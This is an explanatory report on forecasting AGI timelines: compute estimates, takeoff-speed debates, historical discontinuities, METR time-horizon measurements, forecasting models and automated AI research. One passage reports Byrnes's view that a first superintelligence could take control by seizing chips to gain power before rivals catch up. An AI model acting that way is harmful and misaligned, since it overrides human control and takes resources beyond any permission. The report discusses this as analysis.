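| Brain's computing rate (FLOP per second) | Total over 20 years (FLOP) | Compared with GPT-4's 2 × 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13, Carlsmith's low end | 6 × 10^21 | About 3,000 times less |
| 10^14, Byrnes's choice | 6 × 10^22 | About 300 times less |
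| 10^17, Carlsmith's high end | 6 × 10^25 | About 3 times more |

If the top of the range is right, training would not be very cheap. Even at Byrnes's figure, a single RTX 4090 would need about 24 years for the training. Byrnes expects "many months", so he must also assume that the true figure is lower or that an AI would waste much less of its training time than a child wastes of childhood.

A commenter on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* objects that a GPU reaches full speed only on dense blocks of arithmetic, whereas few of the brain's connections are active at any moment. Jacob Cannell, another critic, thinks training would take about 1,000 GPUs because of the memory required. Byrnes first estimated that an adult brain stores at most 10 gigabytes, but raised the limit to 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised thousands of books.

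Byrnes gives a 75% chance that, three years after the method becomes widely known, one such card could run a human-level AGI at human speed. The estimate doesn't cover training the AGI, and the first working version could be much less efficient.

### Christiano: a worse version comes first

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, argues that before anyone has an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably have a slightly worse one that would already transform the world. As a measure of this, he proposed that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. That means growth of about 19% a year before growth of 100%. For comparison, output growing at 3% a year takes about 23 years to double.

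Christiano responds to the chimpanzee example by arguing that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness. Companies do try to make AI useful, so he expects its usefulness to rise fairly steadily. However, he still gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

Yudkowsky replied in 2021 that an AI with 19 of the 20 necessary insights need not have 95% of the ability. AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program, consisted mostly of familiar parts and still broke the trend in computer Go. An hour before the first nuclear chain reaction in Chicago, the pile was almost critical, but it did not give its builders almost as much power. Both men accept that worse versions come first, but they disagree about whether a small difference in design makes only a small difference in what a system can do.

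Yudkowsky expected world output to stay on trend until AGI arrived, so ordinary growth so far is consistent with both his view and Christiano's. Christiano's broader expectation has held up better, because AI has proved famous conjectures and taken over much of the work of programming before meeting most definitions of AGI.

In the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*, a critic named Ryan applies Christiano's argument to a brain-like method. He expects developers to get an inefficient version working on a very large cluster more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU. He adds that they could combine it with language models, which would smooth the transition. Byrnes answers that imitation would hinder such a learner, and that an early version would look unimpressive until it was nearly finished.

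Another commenter adds that evolution works in small steps, so the brain's algorithm must consist of many improvements that were each useful. But someone copying a finished brain might not benefit from each step, just as an engineer rebuilding a modern steam engine one piece at a time might find that it did nothing until the last piece went in.

Much depends on how much compute the method needs when it first works. Ryan estimates that AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero, needed about 30 to 300 times more compute to go from the level of a skilled Go player to far beyond any human. Suppose someone discovers a brain-like method that works with 2 × 10^22 FLOP. GPT-4's training used about 1,000 times that, so a big company could achieve a 300-fold increase in one run. If the first version instead needed the largest cluster in existence, the same increase would take about four years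 at the historical fourfold yearly growth. Byrnes's jump therefore requires the discovery to come from a fairly small experiment.

### Jumps in the history of technology

The research group AI Impacts looked for precedents in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020). It collected suggested examples of sudden progress, found historical data for 38 trends, and measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. For example, if a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year, a new record of 800 is 100 years of progress made in five years, which counts as a jump of 95 years.

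They found 88 jumps of more than ten years, 39 of them more than a hundred. Many of these came from short or noisy trends. Only ten events caused a jump of more than a century that clearly broke with the earlier trend. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes them:

| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | Height of structures | Over 1,000 | Start of a century of rapid pyramid building |
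| *Great Eastern* | Size of ships | About 400 | One engineer's ambition |
| Telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 | Cable replaced ships |
| Telegraph cable, 1866 | The same | 1,335 | The first cable had failed |
| Non-stop Atlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload | 351 | Aircraft gained enough range |
| George Washington Bridge | Length of span | Over 100 | New theory of bridge design |
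| Nuclear weapons | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 | New physics, vast investment |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 | Gave up accuracy for range |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload | About 500 | Rockets gained enough range |
| YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Temperature of superconductors | 140 | New class of material |

How large some of these jumps look depends on how one extends the old trend. Growth in ship size was accelerating, and the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of a curve that allows for this.

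The aircraft and missiles show how steady progress can produce a jump. Planes became faster for years without affecting the record for crossing the Atlantic, because they couldn't fly that far. Once they could, the record improved by all those gains in speed at once. AI could make a similar jump if its other abilities became valuable only once it could finish long jobs without help.

Jumps were also much more common in single features of a product, such as a ship's size, than in broader measures. Single-feature trends had 4.6 jumps each on average, compared with 0.7 for other trends. Nuclear weapons made explosives vastly more powerful by weight, but AI Impacts found no clear jump in the cost-effectiveness of explosives. In 14 of the 15 trends where the pace of progress changed sharply, at least one change coincided with a jump, so a jump may be a sign of faster progress to come.

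About 14% of all progress in these trends came from large, clear jumps. The figure is probably lower for technology in general, because AI Impacts chose cases that looked sudden. *A prior for technological discontinuities* estimates that perhaps 4 in 50 technologies have had such a jump, compared with 12 of AI Impacts' 38 trends, and suggests that even the lower estimate is too high.

Neither of the two AI trends in the study contained a jump of ten years' progress. AlexNet, the neural network that transformed image recognition in 2012, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend, and chess programs improved smoothly from 1984 to 2018. But ten years is a demanding threshold in such a fast-moving field. At the growth in effective compute that Genewein and colleagues estimate, it amounts to a 10-billion-fold gain, so a breakthrough could transform the industry and still fall short. In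 *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, AI Impacts rates the general chance of a large jump as low and calls the arguments that AGI is an exception "uncompelling, but not decisively so".

### Sudden ideas with gradual effects

The transformer appeared in 2017, but researchers were already using attention, its central mechanism, alongside other components that later proved unnecessary. Gundlach estimates that the transformer brought a 77-fold gain at 2017 levels of compute, but even that equals only about three years of growth in the largest training runs. The advantage then grew over the years as companies trained larger models.

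Reasoning models look more like a jump, at least on some tests. After five slow years, the best score on ARC-AGI-1 rose by about 70 points, which would have taken more than 17 years at the old rate of less than 4 points a year. But test-time training had already brought part of that gain, and five years is a short period from which to judge a trend. On the combined measure from Ho, Denain and colleagues, the rate of progress only about doubled, and the change began months before the first reasoning model. This matches Grace's finding that narrow measures jump more often than broad ones.

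By most definitions of AGI, neither idea was the last one needed. That is weak evidence about whether the next idea will be, because the same would be true of every discovery before the final one.

### Who would hold the discovery

Recent breakthroughs in AI have not stayed with one company. Google's researchers published the transformer, and OpenAI built ChatGPT on it. OpenAI's lead with o1 lasted only four months before DeepSeek published its own method. Similarly, after a surprising new superconducting material appeared in 1986, a rapid series of discoveries raised the record temperature from about 30 to 125 kelvins by 1988. Hanson argued that latecomers to the farming and industrial revolutions also gained a great deal.

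Byrnes agrees that a cheap method would spread, and expects tens of thousands of groups to be able to train such an AI once they know how. But he thinks the first superintelligence could take control before the others caught up, partly because it could use any chips it seized to gain more power. Whether it would have time depends on how quickly it improved. Rivals who copied the method in four months would be close behind if progress from first results to superintelligence took two years, but not if it took a single training run of a few weeks.

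Rivals might also have nothing to copy. DeepSeek could see from o1 that long reasoning worked, but Byrnes expects that a brain-like AI would probably reach superintelligence before its developers released any product.

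## How do existing forecasts count the three sources of progress?

Few published forecasts of AGI try to separate what scale, agent software and new methods will each contribute. Most forecasters choose one measurable quantity, such as training compute or the length of the tasks an agent can finish, and extend its past growth. They assume that whatever drove that growth will keep driving it at the same rate.

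Ajeya Cotra's *Biological Anchors* report (2020) and Tom Davidson's takeoff model (2023) both start from compute. METR's time horizons measure the length of the tasks that agents can finish, and the AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, uses these measurements in its forecasts. Surveys and prediction markets collect opinions.

| Forecast | Scale | Agent software | New architectures and learning methods |
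|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Modelled directly | Left out | A steady gain in efficiency |
| Davidson | Modelled directly | Left out | A gain in efficiency that speeds up as AI does more research |
| METR's time horizons | Part of a single trend | Part of the same trend | Part of the same trend |
| AI Futures Project | Modelled directly | Enters through time horizons | The product of research effort |
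| Expert surveys | Up to each respondent | Up to each respondent | Up to each respondent |
| Prediction markets | Up to each trader | Up to each trader | Up to each trader |

### Forecasts that start from compute

Cotra's *Biological Anchors*, written for the funder Open Philanthropy, forecasts when transformative AI will arrive, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. It uses the brain to estimate how much compute it would take to train such a system, then projects when somebody could afford that much. The estimates range from about 10^24 FLOP, which is what a brain running at 10^15 FLOP per second would perform in 30 years, to about 10^41 FLOP, a figure for the computation done by all the nervous systems in evolutionary history.

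Suppose that training AGI with the methods of 2020 would have taken 10^33 FLOP. GPT-3, the best-known large model of that year, used about 3 × 10^23, so developers were about 9.5 factors of ten short. They would close that gap around 2040 if effective compute grew threefold a year, or around 2030 if it grew tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate.

Cotra's forecast originally had a median of about 2050. She moved it to 2040 two years later, after compute and efficiency had grown faster than she expected. Sarma and colleagues report that analyses with newer trend data put the central estimate around 2030.

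This calculation includes new architectures only as part of a smooth fall in the compute required. Cotra in effect assumed that researchers would have found a suitable design by the time they could afford to train it, and Sarma's team notes that nobody has shown that brain-equivalent compute would lead to AGI. Estimates of the compute required differ by 17 orders of magnitude, a gap that would take 17 years to cover at the faster growth rate and about 36 at the slower one.

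Davidson added a feedback loop. In his model, AI can perform a larger share of cognitive tasks as effective compute grows. AI then does more of the work of improving chips and algorithms, which makes effective compute grow faster. His central estimate was that AI would take about three years to go from being able to perform a fifth of cognitive tasks to being able to perform all of them.

Davidson treats tasks as complements, so the ones that AI can't yet do hold back the rest. This is close to the synthesis view, but it applies to kinds of work, not sources of progress. In his model, compute alone determines which tasks AI can do, so AI would become able to do a task that needed a new way of learning on the same schedule as every other task. Sarma and colleagues add that no one has systematically replicated or stress-tested either model.

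### How a time horizon combines everything

METR reports time horizons at success rates of 50% and 80%, measuring each task by how long it takes a person. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the measure. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR pays specialists to attempt most of its tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages their successful times. It runs the agent six times on each task and fits a logistic curve, which has this general form:

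*P*(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^β)

Here *t* is the human time for the task, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The agent has a 50% chance of success when *t* = *h*, so *h* is its 50% time horizon. If β were 1, the agent would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of length *h*/4.

The horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, and faster after that. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. That is a 180-fold increase in 35 months, or a doubling every 4.7 months. But METR's interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which left few that could set an upper limit on its ability. In May, Claude Mythos Preview reached roughly 16 hours, beyond which METR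 calls its measurements unreliable.

Each point on the chart combines several kinds of progress. The developer has given a new model more pretraining, better data and more reinforcement learning. METR then tries it on a small set of practice tasks and chooses a harness that suits it. After running the full test, METR checks whether the agent had enough tokens to finish, and then publishes one number. In logarithms, the yearly growth of that number is a sum:

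growth in log *h* = pretraining + reinforcement learning + longer reasoning + harness

METR can observe only the total growth in the horizon, not how much each source contributes. Suppose, for illustration, that the horizon grows eightfold a year because pretraining, reinforcement learning and the harness each double it. Three more years at that rate would take a 16-hour horizon to 8,192 hours, about four years of full-time work. If the harness stopped improving today, the horizon would reach only 1,024 hours, about half a working year. The chart up to today would look the same in both cases.

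### What the trend can hide

Time horizons can also rise while every model still lacks some ability. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If the next model became perfectly reliable on the mixed third, the success rate on these tasks would rise from about a half to two thirds and the horizon would lengthen, even if the model still failed every task that GPT-5 always failed.

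The choice of tasks matters too. METR's tasks are self-contained, have clear success criteria and can be scored automatically. The human completion times come from people who know no more about the project than a new hire would. An agent that could learn a company's habits over a year would therefore gain little from that ability on these tasks. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, adds that none of the tasks involves dealing with other agents and few penalize mistakes. Witkin concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of knowledge workers.

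METR doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because many agents could divide them up. A real task of that length would require an agent to learn from months of its own failed attempts. Longer tasks should therefore eventually expose a lack of lasting memory, but the trend in task length could appear to hold until METR had enough of these tasks.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report METR's newest measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities still improved exponentially, but the models did badly where success depended on judgment. AI designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them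 useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Evidence from real workplaces supports the same conclusion. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR's trend with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At an 80% success rate, the length of real tasks that AI could handle inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend implied. Naam had little comparable data from Anthropic, and four months is a short period, but data on real work is more useful for forecasting AGI than scores on tidy tasks.

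The AI Futures Project relies heavily on METR's time-horizon measure, which it has called "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". The December 2025 version of its model uses time horizons to estimate when AI will automate coding. It then models how AI automates research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run, with progress limited by the compute available for experiments. The model forecasts when AI will match the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions a simplified version of the model by a METR researcher.

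Of the forecasts in the table, this one comes closest to a combined forecast, because poor research taste or scarce compute can hold back research even when coding is no longer a constraint. The model still includes agent software only through the time horizon. It also doesn't represent particular missing abilities separately, so a new architecture is just one result of more research effort.

### Surveys and markets

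In the large surveys of AI researchers, respondents predict when a milestone will be reached and can assume any route to it. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median date moved from 2060 to 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and from 2164 to 2116 for the full automation of labour. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, but the answers don't show whether respondents had changed their minds about scale, agents or how many ideas were missing. The AAAI survey included a question about the route, but its results can't show what dates respondents who doubted scaling had in mind.

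The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel repeatedly surveys the same kinds of experts. In 2025, a quarter of them gave an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, while another quarter gave 30%. By the end of November 2026, AI had solved two, the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis. The more doubtful experts underestimated progress in mathematics, but this is weaker evidence about work that a computer can't check.

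The median forecast for AGI on the prediction platform Metaculus was about 2070 in 2020 and about 2033 in early 2026. Metaculus has a good record on short-term questions. But its AGI questions need criteria that someone can verify, and Sarma and colleagues think these narrower targets make its dates earlier than those from surveys. Real-money markets also have the problem that few people want to lock up their money for ten years. Market forecasts can change within hours of a new model's release, but each is still a single date, which doesn't show whether traders were responding to the model, its harness or the training method.

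### Where forecasters part ways

Sarma and colleagues argue that it is more useful to look at the beliefs behind the dates than to average them. They describe three groups:

| Group | What its members expect | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling maximalists | AGI from larger versions of present designs and AI-assisted research, with small improvements along the way | Late 2020s to early 2030s |
| Paradigm-shift advocates | A need for targeted new methods, or for a more radical departure | Mid-2030s to 2040s, or 2050s and later |
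| Economic sceptics | Possibly fast technical progress, but slow changes to the economy | 2040s or later for economic transformation |

The more optimistic paradigm-shift advocates come closest to the synthesis view, because they expect scaling to continue and new methods to be necessary. No group treats agent software as a separate source of progress. Sarma's team counts tool use and retrieval as part of the case that current architectures are sufficient, so progress from better harnesses would appear to support the scaling maximalists.

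In their account, the central disagreement is whether larger versions of existing designs will be enough for AGI. They also describe a stronger doubt, that present systems can neither reach AGI nor invent the architectures that would. If this is right, a forecaster can't rely on automated research to supply a missing idea, because a person would have to come up with it first. Thousands of automated researchers could then improve existing methods very quickly without changing the date of AGI.

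Some evidence supports this view. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test in which six models tried to speed up a small language model's training, which volunteers had already made 33 times faster. METR estimated that people had spent about $2,500 on labour for each additional 1% speedup. With budgets of up to $10,000 a run, GPT-5.5 sped up the training by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%, while two older models made no real progress. The project's maintainer thought about 70% of the models' ideas were usable but many were not very original.

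The test was hard because most of the easy improvements were gone, and it didn't include the newest models. It also measured what AI could do alone. The argument about architectures is weaker if people and AI can find the next one together, as Alpöge and Claude did with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

### When AI does the research

Forecasts that include automated research depend heavily on a number usually called *r*, the returns to research. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software and *R* the total research done so far:

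*A* ∝ *R*^*r*

Each doubling of *R* then produces *r* doublings of efficiency. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so research speeds up in proportion to *A*. Each doubling of *R* takes twice as much work as the one before, but the researchers are 2^*r* times faster. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1−*r*) times as long as the last. If the first takes a year, the next three depend on *r* as follows:

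| *r* | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 12 months | 14.8 | 18.2 | 22.4 |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 1.5 | 12 months | 8.5 | 6.0 | 4.2 |

Even when AI does all the work, progress keeps accelerating only if *r* is above 1, and it slows down if *r* is below 1. With an *r* of 1.5, the formula gives infinitely many doublings within 41 months. Genewein and colleagues point out that growth of this kind in real systems normally runs into limits long before that.

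The threshold is higher if the AI researchers get in one another's way. With the λ of 0.5 to 0.7 that Ord estimated for swarms, *r* would have to exceed a value between 1.4 and 2. Experiments also need chips, which faster thinking doesn't supply. But better software can make AI researchers more capable as well as more numerous, which would lower the threshold. The formula leaves out the possibility of a missing idea, because it assumes that enough research will produce any discovery.

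The best evidence comes from METR's report on Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026 after an 11-week investigation. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised METR. On Anthropic's combined benchmark index, the rate of improvement had risen 1.9-fold (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

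METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI but considers this figure very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If the pace doubled, AI on its own would have raised it about 1.8-fold. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff put the gain in their own work at around 12 times. METR gives these quick polls very little weight, but both figures could be true. If AI made about half of the work 12 times faster and left the rest unchanged, the work as a whole would go about 1.8 times faster.

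Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The index also covers tasks whose answers are easy to verify, so it may overstate the improvement in other work. METR found no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts these results several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own successors.) Naam thinks the scenario greatly overestimates AI. Both could be right, because Mowshowitz is judging the pace of research at Anthropic, while Naam is judging the length of real tasks that AI completes at OpenAI.

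A smaller experiment makes a doubling plausible. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster, and METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 matched the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a 1.8-fold speed-up. But this was a pilot on a single task with a measurable goal.

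None of this shows whether *r* is above 1, because research will speed up at any value of *r* while AI is taking over work that people used to do. The threshold matters only after that. A better test would be whether research keeps speeding up once AI does most of the work and the supply of chips is no longer growing faster than before.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he summarised METR as finding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. So for now, forecasters can count on AI to speed up people's search for a new architecture, but they have much less reason to expect it to find one alone.

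### Patel and Erdil

Two forecasts from November 2026 show how much depends on that difference. On 13 November the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel announced that he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. A major reason for the change was the speed of AI's progress in mathematics.

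Two weeks later, in a debate that Patel published, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. Full automation is probably a broader target than Patel's, so they disagree by less than the ten years between their dates.

In 2025 Patel argued that the main obstacle was that models could not learn on the job as people do. His new forecast makes most sense if automated researchers solve that problem or if AI needs less on-the-job learning than he thought. Also in 2025, Erdil argued on Patel's podcast that AI still lacked several abilities and that developers would need far more compute to unlock them. If Erdil is right, a faster search for ideas would help less, because researchers would still have to wait for more chips.

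Patel's forecast therefore depends more on AI research resembling mathematics. A computer can check a proof line by line, however strange the idea behind it, but researchers may find out whether a new learning method works at full scale only after an expensive training run.

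## How would one forecast AGI that needs several advances at once?

The claim that AGI will come from larger models, better agents and new architectures combined could mean that any one of the three would be enough, or that all three are needed. The first reading raises the forecast probability of AGI and the second lowers it. The worked example below shows by how much, using illustrative probabilities except where a source supplies one.

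### Any one of three, or all three

Suppose larger models, better agents and new architectures each have a 40% chance of delivering what their supporters expect within five years, and success in one is no evidence about the others. The chance that all three fail is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 22%, so if any one is enough, the probability of AGI within five years is 78%. If AGI needs all three, the probability is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6%.

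| How the three relate (illustrative) | Any one is enough | All three are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 78% | 6% |
| Equal weight on the rows above and below | 59% | 23% |
| Stand or fall together | 40% | 40% |

The bottom row is extreme, but some linkage is certain, because all three advances depend on the same chips and budgets and increasingly on the same AI research assistants. Linkage raises the estimate if AGI needs all three advances and lowers it if any one would be enough. Forecasters can easily mix the two columns without noticing, by citing three promising routes as grounds for confidence and then saying that each is necessary.

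### Missing breakthroughs as random arrivals

The 40% for new architectures has to come from somewhere. One approach is to guess how many ideas are missing and how often such ideas turn up. Suppose breakthroughs arrive at random, one every three years on average, and are equally likely in any month however long ago the last one came. The chances of seeing at least one or at least two within *t* years are then

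*P*(at least one) = 1 − e^(−*t*/3)

*P*(at least two) = 1 − e^(−*t*/3) × (1 + *t*/3)

If breakthroughs arrive at random, on average once every three years, the chance of none in five years is e^(−5/3), or 19%, so the chance of at least one is 81%. The chance of exactly one is 31%, which leaves 50% for two or more. If AGI needs two breakthroughs, and the search for the second can begin only after the first, the chance of AGI within five years is 50%.

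Nobody knows how many ideas are missing, so the forecaster spreads some weight over the possibilities. With 30% on none, 40% on one and 30% on two, the total is

0.3 × 100% + 0.4 × 81% + 0.3 × 50% = 77%

Using 100% assumes that AGI will certainly arrive within five years if no idea is missing, which ignores the chance that compute or agent software won't be good enough by then.

### Which assumption moves the answer

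A forecaster can replace the assumption about compute with a range for how much AGI needs. Suppose the requirement lies between ten times and ten million times today's effective compute, with each factor of ten equally likely. At the tenfold yearly growth that Genewein and colleagues estimate, five years would cover two thirds of that range, and the 77% would fall to 52%. The table compares this with the effect of changing each of the other assumptions separately.

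| Change to the illustrative forecast | Chance of AGI within five years |
|---|---|
| No change | 77% |
| Separate teams look for two missing ideas at once | 82% |
| The last discovery needs a year to work at full scale | 71% |
| Weights of 60%, 30% and 10% on none, one and two missing | 89% |
| Weights of 10%, 30% and 60% | 64% |
| One breakthrough every 1.5 years | 94% |
| One breakthrough every 6 years | 59% |
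| Compute may fall short, growing tenfold a year | 52% |
| Compute may fall short, growing 3.75-fold a year | 24% |

Compute affects the forecast most, followed by the arrival rate. Quite different weights on how many ideas are missing change the result by only 12 or 13 points either way, so arguing about that number does little to settle the forecast.

The tenfold compute growth rate creates a risk of double counting because it includes a threefold yearly gain from better algorithms, while the 3.75-fold rate covers only hardware and spending. A new learning method that improves efficiency would already be part of the threefold gain, so a forecaster who also counts it as a breakthrough counts it twice. Leaving out all algorithmic progress omits too much, because most refinements are not breakthroughs. Given the other assumptions, the true figure probably lies between 24% and 52%.

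Compute and ideas also interact. If a breakthrough cut the compute AGI needs by a factor of ten, the 52% would rise to 59%.

### What past breakthroughs can support

The record is too short to determine how often breakthroughs arrive. A strict list since 2012 might contain AlexNet (2012), the transformer (2017) and reasoning models (2024). Epoch AI's *AI software progress* rates reasoning models as big an improvement as the transformer, at least on some benchmarks. Three breakthroughs in 14 years is about one every five years, which lowers the forecast from 77% to 65%.

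Three breakthroughs in 14 years are too few to estimate the rate precisely. A random process that produced them could have a true average of anywhere from one every 1.8 years to one every 17 years (a 90% interval), which would put the forecast anywhere from 90% to 41%. The estimated rate also depends on which advances are counted and when the count starts. Adding the Chinchilla recipe, mixture-of-experts designs and training on human feedback would double it, and starting in the year of a famous breakthrough inflates it.

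Another problem is that past breakthroughs did not supply the abilities people now call missing. None of the three on the strict list gave models lasting learning. If only one breakthrough in three were of the kind AGI needs, the rate would fall from one every three years to one every nine, and the 77% would drop to 50%.

Tom Davidson's 2021 model, as Epoch AI explains it, forecasts AGI without counting breakthroughs. It treats each calendar year as one attempt to build AGI, with a constant but unknown chance of success, and estimates that chance from the number of failures so far. The simplest version is Laplace's rule of succession, which gives a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of success on the next attempt after *n* failures. Seventy years without AGI would imply a 1.4% chance for the next year and about 7% for the next five. Davidson's more careful version gave 6% by 2030, according to Epoch AI.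 The method is a useful check on enthusiasm, but it doesn't account for partial progress, so a year of major advances short of AGI counts as the same kind of failure as a year with none.

Genewein and colleagues think true paradigm shifts are nearly impossible to predict, so they would object to forecasting them at all. That is a good reason to doubt any particular rate. But a forecaster who refuses to choose a rate and leaves paradigm shifts out is in effect assuming either that AGI does not need them or that they will not come. It seems better to use a wide range of rates and show the forecast at both ends. The objection is weaker for continual learning and longer memory, which Genewein and colleagues count as evolutions rather than paradigm shifts.

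Their account does undermine the arrival model's assumption that breakthroughs come randomly at a constant rate. If new paradigms come mainly when the present one stops improving, as they expect, breakthroughs would be rare while scaling worked and more frequent once it stopped. A constant rate may therefore be too pessimistic in the cases where AGI needs a new idea.

### If AI speeds up the search

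Doubling the arrival rate immediately would raise the forecast from 77% to 94%, while doubling it after two years would raise it to 90%. METR estimates that Anthropic has doubled its rate of improvement on well-specified tasks, which makes a doubling plausible, but that estimate concerns ordinary progress, and breakthroughs may not speed up in the same way.

Suppose half of the three years goes into finding the right idea and half into testing it, and AI doubles the speed of testing but not of finding ideas. The average wait then falls only to 2.25 years, and the forecast rises to 85%.

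Most of the available evidence measures effort rather than output. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra is its first externally released model to meet its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, according to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at public prices, was doubling roughly every month. A measure closer to output is the share of working days on which contributors to OpenAI's Codex merged code that took very high effort. Epoch AI reports that it rose from about 2% to about 8% in the year to the second quarter of 2026. But this share could miss a new way of learning, which may take very little code.

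Genewein and colleagues describe an "abstraction barrier" that gives reason to doubt AI will supply the new ideas. Models learn from concepts that people have already formed. They think it highly improbable that a present-day model would arrive at general relativity if it were trained on an equally vast body of text containing only the science known before Newton. If they are right, AI will make testing and combining ideas much faster but won't come up with the missing one. Their example is a thought experiment, though, and AI's recent proofs show that combining known ideas can achieve a lot.

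Research may also get harder as the easy ideas run out. By one estimate, keeping up the historical pace of improvement in computer chips now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. That increase in human researchers took half a century, but if effective compute grows tenfold a year, it could run 18 times as many artificial researchers after little more than a year. Running them might, however, leave too few chips for their experiments.

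### The multiple-stage fallacy

Forecasts that multiply many probabilities have a deservedly bad reputation. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. He gave Trump at best a 50% chance of passing each, which comes to about a 2% chance of winning. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the six, and prediction markets put his chances at 75%, although a 50% chance at each of the two remaining stages would have implied 25%.

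Multiplying the probabilities of many required stages can make an outcome look too unlikely, an error Yudkowsky called the multiple-stage fallacy. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, the blogger jefftk (2016) quotes three reasons for it. Forecasters estimate the later stages from the world as it is today, when they should assume that the earlier stages have already succeeded. They overlook paths that skip a stage. They also avoid extreme probabilities, so a long enough list of stages will make anything look unlikely. Someone who never goes above 80% for a stage will give a claim with ten stages no more than 11%.

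A numerical example using the arrival model shows the mistake about later stages. Suppose a forecaster thinks it equally likely that breakthroughs come every 1.5 years or every 6 years on average. The chance of at least one in the coming year is then 32%. If one does arrive, the probability of the faster rate rises to 76%, and the chance of a breakthrough the following year rises to 41%. The chance of a breakthrough in both years is therefore 13%, rather than the 10% found by multiplying 32% by itself. For a breakthrough in each of five consecutive years, multiplying the 32% chances together gives only about a quarter of the correct probability.

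Yudkowsky's worst example was an estimate by jefftk of the chance that cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) will work. jefftk replied that each probability in the estimate already assumed the earlier steps had succeeded, and that no other path to revival seemed likely enough to matter. He had also wanted the answer to come out high. He conceded that it is hard to properly imagine a world in which several surprising things have happened, but defended the method because it makes people think through the steps, and because businesses routinely use it with fair success to estimate how many visitors will become customers.

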